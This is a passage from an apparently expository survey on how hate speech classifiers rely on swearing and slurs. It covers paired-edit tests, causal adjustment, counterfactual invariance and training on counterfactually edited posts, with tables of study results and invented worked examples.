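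The more basic weakness is that posts with the cue may differ from the rest in other ways. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, rather than from the name of the group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the name, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Conversely, in real data, a topic or dialect can produce what looks like an effect of swearing.

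### Paired edits

Comparing a post with an edited copy of itself removes those differences. The tester rewrites each post so that its style changes and its meaning stays the same, scores both versions, and averages the change:

$$\bar{\Delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the rougher version of post *i*, *x̃<sub>i</sub>* is the milder one, and *f* is the classifier's score. This measures reliance most directly because only the cue is supposed to change.

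Suppose a classifier gives "F\*cking hell, what a day" a score of 0.62 and "Goodness me, what a day" a score of 0.08. The change is 0.54, and a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the first version. If two further pairs change by 0.10 and −0.04, the average change is 0.20. Negative changes partly cancel positive ones, so the average size of the change (0.23 here) is also worth reporting, as is the number of pairs in which the decision flips (one, if neither of the other pairs crosses the threshold).

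The average also depends on which posts the tester edits. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms, scores changed less in hateful sentences than in harmless ones. A score can't exceed 1, so when other hostile words have already brought it close to 1, one more changes it little. A classifier that relies heavily on slurs could therefore look robust on a set of very crude posts. One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score, instead of raw scores. A drop from 0.99 to 0.95 and a drop from 0.50 to 0.46 are both 0.04, but in log-odds the first is about ten times as large (1.65 against 0.16).

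Most published pairs change the group a sentence mentions but not its style, though they still show what pairing can detect. Wang and Song compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 Preview, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you." as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The same comparison would work with polite and crude versions of each sentence in place of the seven groups.

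Some researchers count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right. Wang and Song found that this measure adds almost no information beyond the separate accuracies on the original and edited versions. Multiplying those two accuracies always gave a number within 0.008 of the share of pairs with both versions right.

The word-level analysis that Hartmann and colleagues used to find Perspective's triggers works on a similar principle. A program replaces different combinations of words with a placeholder, records each new score, and calculates how much each word contributes on average. This method needs no human editor, but it took more than a million queries even though they applied it only to posts that the services had misjudged. It also tests the classifier on sentences containing placeholders, which people would not post.

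### When the edit softens the message

Hartmann and colleagues required that both versions of an identity swap carry the same or a neutral meaning, and that the swapped word not interact with its context, for instance by calling up a stereotype. They used only neutral group names because they considered toxic pairs too demanding to construct.

Edits to slurs can hardly meet those conditions. In HateCheck's template "You are just a [slur] to me," replacing a slur for Muslims with "Muslim" keeps the target and the grammar but removes much of the contempt. A careful human reader would also be less sure that the new sentence is hateful, so a drop in the classifier's score may be correct.

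In principle, human ratings can separate the legitimate part of the fall from the rest. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of annotators who call version *x* hateful under a fixed definition. Then

$$\text{excess reliance}=\big[f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\big]-\big[h(x)-h(\tilde{x})\big]$$

In an invented example, if the classifier's score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 while the share of annotators who label the text hateful falls from 95% to 60%, the change in meaning accounts for 0.35 of the 0.50 drop and the other 0.15 is excess. This subtraction assumes that the classifier's scores behave like probabilities. A tester who skipped the second round of annotation would attribute the whole drop to style.

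Even this correction depends on the annotators, who may react to rough wording themselves. If they overrate the crude version, the subtraction removes too much and hides some of the classifier's reliance on style. The replacement word "Muslim" can also hide some of it, because it is an identity term. If the classifier also raises its score for identity terms, replacing the slur with "Muslim" will lower the score by less than the slur had raised it.

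One way to test whether a classifier relies on style is to tone down the language in harmless posts. The milder version won't be hateful either, so if the classifier flags only the original, it was wrong to flag it. This works for swearing and reclaimed slurs, provided that the original really was harmless. It can't show whether a classifier misses polite hate. To test that, an editor has to rewrite hateful posts politely, and annotators have to confirm that each rewritten post is still hateful before it enters the test.

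### Training on one style and testing on another

Researchers can test a finished classifier by editing single posts. They can also test how a training procedure works when all the hateful examples share one style. To do this, they train one classifier on explicit hate and harmless posts, train another on implicit hate and harmless posts, and test each on both kinds of hate. The invented figures below show the share of hateful posts each classifier would catch.

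| Training data | Explicit test posts | Implicit test posts |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | 92% | 35% |
| Implicit hate | 70% | 78% |

The drop from 92% to 35% across the top row may not be entirely due to reliance on slurs, because implicit hate may be harder to recognise. Comparing the classifiers in the right-hand column is fairer because both are tested on the same posts. The classifier trained on explicit hate catches 35% of them, and the one trained on implicit hate catches 78%. That 43-point gap could arise because the first classifier relied on slurs, or because it never saw the stereotypes and coded words that implicit hate uses. The reverse test measures whether a classifier trained on implicit hate can recognise attacks that contain slurs.

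Three datasets commonly supply the implicit hate, and they differ in ways that affect the result.

- **Latent Hatred**, which ElSherief and colleagues published in 2021, consists of tweets by US hate groups and their followers, sorted into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither.
- **ToxiGen**, mostly machine-written, includes a statement that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a slur.
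- **IsHate** pools posts from several earlier datasets and labels the hateful ones as explicit or implicit.

Moving from tweets to ToxiGen changes the style, but it also changes the writer from a person to a language model, so either change could cause a fall in recall. Latent Hatred and IsHate allow a cleaner comparison because each contains both explicit and implicit hate. The harmless posts in the explicit and implicit test sets also have to match. If they are full of swearing in the explicit set and bland in the implicit set, the false positive rates aren't comparable.

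Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services shows how much results depend on the dataset. It compares only finished products, and most providers disclose little about how they built them. The table gives the share of hateful posts that two of the services missed. Its datasets include Civil Comments, which contains longer, mostly explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a human-written collection focused on implicit hate and stereotypes.

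| Dataset | Main style of hate | Amazon Comprehend | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Explicit | 8% | 21% |
| HateXplain | Explicit | 20% | 21% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Implicit | 25% | 55% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit | 52% | 75% |

Both services missed more implicit hate, but Amazon's miss rate on the human-written implicit posts was close to its rate on HateXplain. HateXplain, the explicit dataset, was harder for Perspective by a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Perspective ranked a random hateful post above a random harmless one only 70% of the time on HateXplain, compared with 83% on ToxiGen, probably because HateXplain's harmless posts often contain rough words too. Reporting only missed hate would leave out this difference.

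### How often researchers test for bias

Many studies run none of these tests. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy graded 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection, published between 2017 and 2025, against ten quality criteria. According to Vergani's summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, fewer than the 44.6% that gave information about computing costs. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate.

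Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report a fairness evaluation. But fairness evaluations in this field often compare error rates between target groups, as Wang and Song did. A study can do that thoroughly without checking whether swearing changes the classifier's predictions, so the share of studies that test for reliance on style is probably below 35.7%.

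## When a style cue counts as spurious

A paired edit can show that removing a slur lowers a classifier's score. Whether the drop is a fault depends on whether the slur helped make the post hateful. Causal remedies usually assume it did not. Zhao and colleagues, for example, build their classifier on the premise that hate depends on the writer's motivation and not on style.

Researchers also use the word "spurious" in several senses. In statistics it usually means non-causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists other definitions from language research: a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, one that works for some examples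 but not in general, and any correlation between a single word and a label. If a slur predicts hate on most platforms but not in a community that reclaims it, the correlation is spurious under the second of these definitions but not the first, because there is an obvious reason for it.

### A causal graph of a post and its label

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. A simple graph for hate speech starts with the platform, whose users, topics and moderation rules influence writers' intent, targets and style. These three together produce the post, and the label follows. Zhao and colleagues use a fuller version of this graph. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparser one, in which the platform influences only the target. The dispute over style is about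 which arrows lead to the label.

Suppose the label depends only on a post's intent and target. Style and label are then correlated only because the platform influences both. Rewording a post without changing its intent or target would never change the correct label, so style is spurious in the causal sense.

If annotators also react to style, as Sap and colleagues' experiment on dialect suggests, then style affects the recorded label but not whether the post is hateful. A causal test applied to the recorded labels would therefore count style as genuine. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) calls a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in a sentence's label. A slur could pass that test merely because annotators dislike the word.

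A third possibility is that the slur is part of the attack. If using it degrades the target, the causal graph has an arrow from style to hatefulness, and a classifier that ignores the slur discards relevant evidence.

### Adjusting for the platform

If the platform is the only reason that style and label are correlated, a researcher can remove its influence by calculation. The non-causal link is a "backdoor" path, which runs from style back to the platform and then through intent to the label. The backdoor adjustment formula closes it:

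$$P(Y=1\mid do(S=s))=\sum_{u}P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,U=u)\,P(U=u)$$

*Y* = 1 means the post is hateful, *S* is its style, and *U* is its platform. The term *do*(*S* = *s*) means setting the style of every post to *s* and leaving everything else unchanged. The formula gives the average hate rate for that style across platforms, weighted by platform size.

In an invented example, two platforms have the same number of posts. On platform A, 80% of posts contain slurs, and the hate rate is 60% for posts with and without them. On platform B, 20% contain slurs, and the hate rate is 10% for both kinds of post. Platform A supplies 80% of all posts with slurs, so their overall hate rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. It supplies only 20% of the posts without slurs, so their rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The adjustment weights the platforms equally for both kinds of post, and both rates become 0.5 ×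 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. After this reweighting, slurs no longer help a classifier predict hate in the training data.

The adjustment corrects only for differences between platforms. Suppose that annotators label every hateful post correctly but also label as hateful half of the harmless posts that contain slurs. The share of posts with slurs labelled hateful then rises from 60% to 80% on A and from 10% to 55% on B.

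| Labels | Posts | Platform A | Platform B | Both, raw | Both, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | With slurs | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Correct | Without slurs | 60% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Influenced by wording | With slurs | 80% | 55% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Influenced by wording | Without slurs | 60% | 10% | 20% | 35% |

With these labels the raw gap is 55 percentage points, and adjustment reduces it only to 32.5. If annotators labelled a post hateful exactly when it contained a slur, the gap would be 100 points before and after adjustment.

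The counts in the lower half of the table can't by themselves show that the annotators made mistakes, because correct labels could produce the same counts. Slurs may be part of the attack and turn half of the otherwise harmless posts hateful. Or hateful writers may choose slurs more often than other writers on the same platform. That would add an arrow from intent to style, which the simple graph leaves out, and adjusting for the platform would not close the new backdoor path. Relabelling would correct annotators' mistakes, but it would make the labels worse if the slurs were part of the attack.

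### Counterfactual invariance

Adjustment changes the data, but researchers can also place a requirement on the classifier. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier *f* counterfactually invariant to style if

$$f(X(s))=f(X(s'))\quad\text{for all styles } s \text{ and } s'$$

where *X*(*s*) is the post as it would have read in style *s*, with all else fixed. Paired edits test this one post at a time, but for most training posts nobody has written the second version.

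Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a condition that an invariant classifier's scores must meet in ordinary data that record each post's style and label. The condition depends on whether the text influences the label or the label influences the text, and on why style and label are correlated. They may share a common cause (confounding), or the way posts were chosen may have linked them (selection). A dataset of posts reported by users would involve selection, because people seldom report a harmless post unless its wording is rough.

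| Direction of causation | Source of the correlation | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label influences text | Confounding or selection | Same distribution of scores for both styles among hateful posts, and again among harmless posts |
| Text influences label | Confounding only | Same distribution of scores for both styles over all posts |
| Text influences label | Selection only | Same as for "label influences text", provided the correlation is purely spurious |

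"Purely spurious" means that once you know the style and the parts of the text it doesn't affect, the remaining wording adds no information about the label.

It isn't obvious which row applies to hate speech. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats intent as an effect of the text if other people annotate it afterwards, and as a cause if authors state it before they write. Most hate speech datasets are annotated afterwards. HateCheck is an exception, since its makers wrote sentences to fit labels they had already chosen. But if the label stands for the writer's intent rather than the annotators' judgment, it could precede the text even in an annotated dataset. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" for much the same reason.

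To enforce either condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance between the score distributions for the two styles. An overall penalty compares these distributions over all posts, while a within-label penalty compares them separately among hateful and harmless posts. The choice of penalty matters because the two conditions generally conflict.

Veitch and colleagues' experiments used BERT and Amazon reviews, not hate speech. In one, the model had to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and the cue that shouldn't matter was the reviewer's sentiment. The product category influences the text, so the within-label penalty is the right one under the theory. That penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the overall penalty made them more sensitive. In a second experiment, the cue was an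 artificial marking on the words "the" and "a". Changing it flipped 1.4% of predictions under the best within-label penalty and 2.8% under the best overall one. The overall penalty suited a third task, predicting readers' "helpful" votes, where the text influences the label.

With the two invented platforms, a developer could follow the table and still choose badly. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones, whatever their wording. With correct labels, it flags 50% of posts with slurs and 26% of posts without slurs, because posts with slurs come mostly from the more hateful platform. Annotators label the text and the platform is a confounder, so the table seems to require equal scores over all posts. But the overall penalty would push this classifier to miss more hateful posts with slurs or to flag more harmless posts without them.

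The table misleads here because Veitch and colleagues assume that the parts of a text that style doesn't affect are also statistically independent of style. That assumption fails in this example because the platform influences both intent and style. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more information than necessary in such cases. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, derive a more general condition, which here amounts to comparing the two styles within each platform. The classifier passes because it flags 58% of posts in either style on A and 18% of posts in either style on B.

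Passing such a test is weak evidence that a classifier ignores style. For example, a classifier might flag posts about immigrants only if they contain a slur, and posts about women only if they do not. If posts with and without slurs are each split evenly between the two groups, it flags 50% of posts in both styles, but adding or removing a slur reverses every decision. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often decisions can change in this way. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant classifier can use only inputs that style does not affect. If style affects every part of a post, the only such classifier gives all posts the same score. Developers can therefore hope at best for approximate invariance, and they need edited pairs to measure it.

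### Irrelevant cues and necessary cues

Making a classifier invariant to a cue is sensible only if the cue has no bearing on the label, and correlations can't establish that. Eisenstein illustrates this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, though replacing it with another dish usually wouldn't change the sentiment. If negation is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, it doesn't predict sentiment, though adding "isn't" to a sentence can reverse it. Similarly, slurs could be equally common in a dataset's hateful and harmless posts, and so not predict the label, even if some posts are hateful only because they contain a slur.

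Eisenstein was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Under that definition, a label's correlation with "amazing" is as spurious as its correlation with "pizza". Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn that knowledge into two quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a label would change if the cue were absent. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For a cue *c* and the label "hateful", and averaging over the rest of the text, these are

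$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(\text{no }c)=0\mid c\text{ present},\,Y=1\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(c)=1\mid c\text{ absent},\,Y=0\big)$$

where *Y*(*c*) is the label the post would have with the cue and *Y*(no *c*) the label it would have without it. Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS. An irrelevant cue, such as a director's name in a film review, scores low on both quantities. The word "not" often has a high PN but a low PS, because its effect depends on the words around it. Even a perfect reader has to use it.

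They compared the two kinds of cue on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added so that it usually accompanied the "neither" label. The necessary cue was the share of words the two sentences had in common. After balancing the labels, they trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with one value of a cue and tested it on examples with the other. Performance barely changed for "!!" but differed widely for shared words. They also deleted information about each cue from the model's internal representation. Accuracy on the hardest group of examples fell sharply when they did this for shared words but hardly changed for "!!".

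Necessary cues also make tests harder to interpret. On pairs that shared most of their words but did not follow from each other, the same model was 56% accurate on one test set and 94% on another. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in training, such as passives, so some of the model's errors may not have come from relying on shared words. Tests on harmless posts with slurs are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a classifier that wrongly flags a quoted slur may give too much weight to the word or may be unable to recognize quotation.

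### Are slurs spurious?

Swear words that aren't tied to a group are nearly irrelevant when the label is hate speech. "F\*cking hell, what a day" attacks no one with or without the swear word, and a call to expel a minority is still hateful without its expletives. But swearing is legitimate evidence for a "toxic" label that covers rudeness.

Slurs are harder to classify as spurious or legitimate cues, but a slur is clearly not enough to make a text harmful. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates, inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs and had gender-queer annotators judge the results. The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not. Although part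 of that difference came from the instructions, which listed pejorative slurs and attacks on minorities as harmful only when they came from outsiders, the presence of a slur did not determine the judgement by itself.

The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in the scores of three language models that received no information about the author. Those models are old, but the gap suggests that they relied too heavily on the slur itself. The study could not test whether a slur was necessary to the scores, since every text contained one.

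Chance and colleagues also studied only posts with slurs, and their annotators called the use derogatory in 58.5% of judgements. When annotators considered a post derogatory, they tended to treat it the same regardless of who wrote it, although the samples were too small for statistical significance. Dorn and colleagues chose their templates as examples of non-derogatory use, so the two sets of results are consistent if the author's identity matters mainly when nothing else in the post is an attack.

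Whether a slur is necessary depends on the post and on what replaces the slur. The slur carries most of the contempt in "You are just a [slur] to me" but adds little to a threat to kill members of a group. Joshi and colleagues' definition of PN replaces the cue with a random word that fits the sentence, which usually removes the target as well as the contempt. Suppose random words would make 70 of 100 hateful posts harmless, but neutral names for the same group would make only 25 harmless. PN would then be 0.70 with random words and 0.25 with neutral names, and only the lower figure isolates style.

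Philosophers disagree about what a slur adds to the neutral name for a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* says racial slurs function to spread racism among speakers, which supports treating the slur as part of the attack. Antony (2026), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, holds that a slur means no more than its neutral counterpart, but accepts that choosing it over a neutral word can reveal the speaker's attitude. On that view, a slur is evidence of intent, as many other word choices are.

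A classifier can't observe intent, so it is reasonable for it to use a slur as evidence of hate even if the slur itself does no harm. But it would be a mistake to give the slur the same weight in a community that reclaims the word as elsewhere, because hateful and harmless writers there may use it equally often.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, similarly argue that words like these have both a useful and a misleading influence, and that removing both lowers accuracy. They report that 95% of the tweets containing "f\*ck" in the Founta data are toxic, but this is weaker evidence of a useful influence than it seems, because the figure reflects the merged "toxic" label and a sampling rule that favoured offensive words. By the same measure, 76% of tweets containing "black" are toxic, and few people would call that word a useful sign of toxicity.

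On balance, a slur is what Joshi and colleagues call a necessary but insufficient cue when it expresses a post's contempt, and it is nearly irrelevant when other words convey the attack. Full invariance to slurs is therefore the wrong goal. Veitch and colleagues note that an invariant classifier ignores wording that style affects, even when that wording would help in every setting. Joshi and colleagues object that Veitch and colleagues' main results assume purely spurious correlations, which they consider less common in language tasks.

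Recent work applies invariance more selectively. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect a correct response, and trained the model to respond consistently only when the difference should not matter. Developers could sort pairs of crude and polite versions of a post in the same way, and require equal scores only where annotators judge that both versions deserve the same label.

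The remaining pairs would be useful for what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit should change the label. A classifier that ignored slurs would do well on the invariance pairs, but it would give the same score to "You are just a [slur] to me" and to the same sentence with a neutral word in place of the slur.

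## Training on counterfactually edited posts

Developers can use pairs of original and edited posts to train a classifier as well as to test one. They take a labelled post, have an editor change as little of it as possible, give the new version the correct label, and train on both. Researchers call the enlarged training set counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

### What different edits teach

Most CAD consists of edits that flip the label, but edits that leave the label unchanged can also be useful.

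| Edit | Before | After | Label | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the group | "I do not like female engineering teachers" | "I do not like engineering teachers" | Sexist → not sexist | Mentioning the group matters |
| Change the attitude | "I do not like female engineering teachers" | "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers" | Sexist → not sexist | The attitude matters |
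| Swap the group | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Harmless, unchanged | The choice of group doesn't matter |
| Remove swearing | "F\*cking hell, what a day" | "Goodness me, what a day" | Harmless, unchanged | Swearing doesn't matter |
| Make an attack polite | "Kick the [slur] out of the country" | "That community ought to leave the country" | Hateful, unchanged | Politeness doesn't make an attack harmless |

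The sentence about teachers comes from *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), where ChatGPT wrote the "no preference" version. The pair about gay and straight people comes from *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025).

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe edits that keep the label as a way to stop a model from changing its prediction for irrelevant changes to the text, and edits that flip the label as a way to make it change its prediction for relevant ones.

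An edit that flips a post's label also affects what the classifier learns about the words left unchanged. Suppose an editor makes a hateful post harmless but keeps its swear word. The swear word now appears once under each label, so it can't help the classifier tell the two versions apart. In principle, CAD can therefore reduce reliance on swearing even if nobody edits the swearing. But often the quickest way to make a hateful post harmless is to delete the slur or insult. From that pair, the classifier learns that the rough word made the difference, which strengthens the link between rough words and hate that the developer may want to weaken.

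### Origins

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method for film reviews and for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They asked crowdworkers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The crowdworkers still had a lot of freedom, and when two of them revised the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 25%.

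A small neural network trained on 1,707 original film reviews was 79.3% accurate on other originals but only 55.7% accurate on edited reviews. Training on originals and edits together raised accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews, and a film's genre stopped predicting whether the review was favourable. When trained only on originals, BERT lost less accuracy on the edited reviews than the small network did.

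Identity swaps have a separate history. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) calls a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon$$

for every post *x* and every version *x′* that refers to a different group, where ε is the largest change in score that the developer will tolerate. This resembles the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, with the group in place of style and some room for error.

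### More hate caught, more harmless posts flagged

In 2022, Sen and colleagues tested whether CAD makes classifiers treat identity terms themselves as a sign of hate. They trained logistic regression and BERT on original posts only, and again on a mix of originals and human edits. For hate speech, edits made up about half the mix, some turning hateful posts harmless and others turning harmless posts hateful. For sexism, they had only edits from sexist to non-sexist, and the mix was 50% sexist originals, 25% non-sexist originals and 25% edits.

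The table shows each score without edits and then with them. The first four rows are for posts that contain identity terms and come from datasets the classifiers had not trained on.

| Test posts | Task | Classifier | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-term posts | Hate speech | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Identity-term posts | Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
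| Identity-term posts | Sexism | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Identity-term posts | Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| HateCheck | Hate speech | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| HateCheck | Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
| HateCheck | Sexism | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| HateCheck | Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

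Macro-F1 rose and misses fell in every comparison, but false positives also rose in all but one, BERT on HateCheck's hate speech cases. On the hate speech test set of tweets with identity terms, BERT caught about 125 more of the 625 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 60 more of the 865 harmless ones.

Some of this is because BERT flagged more tweets overall. Training on the edits raised the share of those tweets it flagged from 44% to 57%, when only 42% were hateful. But BERT also got better at distinguishing hateful tweets from harmless ones. Its flagging rate was 20 percentage points higher for hateful tweets than for harmless ones without the edits, and 33 points higher with them. A higher threshold might therefore have kept some of the gain without the extra false positives, but Sen and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold, so their results can't show whether it would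 have.

The edits may explain much of the rise in false positives. Suppose a training set has 100 sexist posts, all of which mention women, and 100 harmless posts, 30 of which mention women. Of the posts that mention women, 77% are sexist. The developer then replaces half the harmless posts with edited versions of sexist ones, as in the sexism mix. If the editors deleted the gendered words, only 15 harmless posts still mention women, and that share rises to 87%. If they kept the gendered words and changed the opinion, 65 harmless posts mention women, and the share falls to 61%.

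### Why BERT improved on HateCheck

Sen and colleagues found that the HateCheck sentences BERT classified correctly only after training on edits included friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". About 55% of the hate speech edits had changed words that express feeling, so BERT's training data contained many pairs in which such words decided the label. Real tweets are seldom as clear as HateCheck's sentences.

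The training data may also have suited the test, because the hate speech posts came from a dataset built, like HateCheck, to challenge classifiers. But logistic regression trained on the same data flagged slightly more harmless HateCheck cases than before, so the improvement also depended on the model.

Sen and colleagues trained more classifiers to compare two types of edit, using training sets in which 20% of the posts were edited. One type changed the words that define the topic, which are gendered words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. The other changed something else, for example by inserting a negation. On HateCheck, BERT produced the most false positives for both tasks when it was trained on edits to the defining words. Training on an equal mix of the two types reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1.

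A likely reason is that edits to other words leave the identity term in place. "Muslims" then appears in both a hateful post and its harmless version, so the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. Edits to the defining words correctly teach the classifier that the target matters, but without the other type of edit it can learn to rely on the target alone.

The evidence for mixing the two kinds of edits is weaker on the other test sets. On the tweets with identity terms, there was no clear ranking. On posts from the original hate speech dataset, training on edits to other words did best, with a false positive rate of 0% for BERT, compared with 2% for the mix and 8% for edits to defining words. That test had only about 40 harmless posts, so 8% is about three mistakes.

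### Edits help only with the features they change

Joshi and He use a simple linear model to show why the choice of edits matters. Some features are genuine, meaning their relation to the label holds everywhere, and others are spurious. An ideal editor flips the label by changing all the genuine features and nothing else. Each spurious feature then appears equally often under both labels, so training gives it no weight. But the same is true of any genuine feature the editor leaves unchanged, so it also gets no weight.

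The following invented example applies their model to hate speech. Three cues are equally informative in the training data: a demeaning claim, a reference to a protected group, and swearing. Each averages +1 in hateful posts and −1 in harmless ones, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The classifier adds up the cues, using weights fitted by least squares, and flags any post with a positive total. The last two columns show its accuracy in a new community where swearing is unrelated to hate, and in another where harmless posts contain more swearing than hateful ones.

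| Training data | Weight on claim | Weight on group | Weight on swearing | Swearing uninformative | Swearing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 88% | 72% |
| Edits change claim and group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92% | 92% |
| Edits change group only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Editing only the group stops the classifier from relying on swearing, but also makes it ignore the demeaning claim. In the community where swearing is uninformative, this does more harm than good. Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none if the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal. In this example, though, even incomplete edits beat ordinary training if the correlation between swearing and hate speech reverses.

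They found the same pattern with RoBERTa on language inference. They trained it on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on a similar number of unedited examples. Training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0% on examples where an edit had changed a negation. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a separate dataset.

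Edits can also create new spurious cues. Crowdworkers often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding a negative word, which made "not" an even stronger sign of contradiction. On a test designed to counter that cue, accuracy was 57.5% with unedited training data and 49.6% with edits. An editor who always makes hateful posts harmless by deleting the slur would create the same problem for hate speech.

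Edited examples are also worth making only if they help more than additional ordinary examples would. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edits improved language inference on new data, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited examples. Joshi and He found that edited examples had an advantage over unedited ones only below about 2,000 examples. The effect of edits also depended on the model. In one comparison on new data, they barely changed BERT's accuracy (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

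The results for hate speech are more favourable. Sen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data, and those trained partly on human edits did better on new hate speech datasets than those trained only on original posts. Hate speech datasets may benefit more because the wording of their original examples is so skewed, but no study in either literature has tested that explanation.

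### Finding the patterns to edit

Human editors choose what to change. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, instead used a program to look for suspicious patterns in nine hate speech datasets. They found more than 80 identity words that predicted the hateful label. To look for grammatical patterns, their program learned a grammar from each dataset without human help, then measured which pieces of sentence structure were associated with the label.

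Of the 180 patterns examined, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the" and "any other", 7.2% were hashtags attached to insults, 6.7% were aggressive actions, and 2.8% were phrases in capitals. Several of these categories are style cues.

A pattern that predicts the label isn't necessarily spurious, so Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called relative spuriousness:

$$\mathrm{RS}=\big[p_{\text{own}}(x)-p_{\text{own}}(x')\big]-\big[p_{\text{all}}(x)-p_{\text{all}}(x')\big]$$

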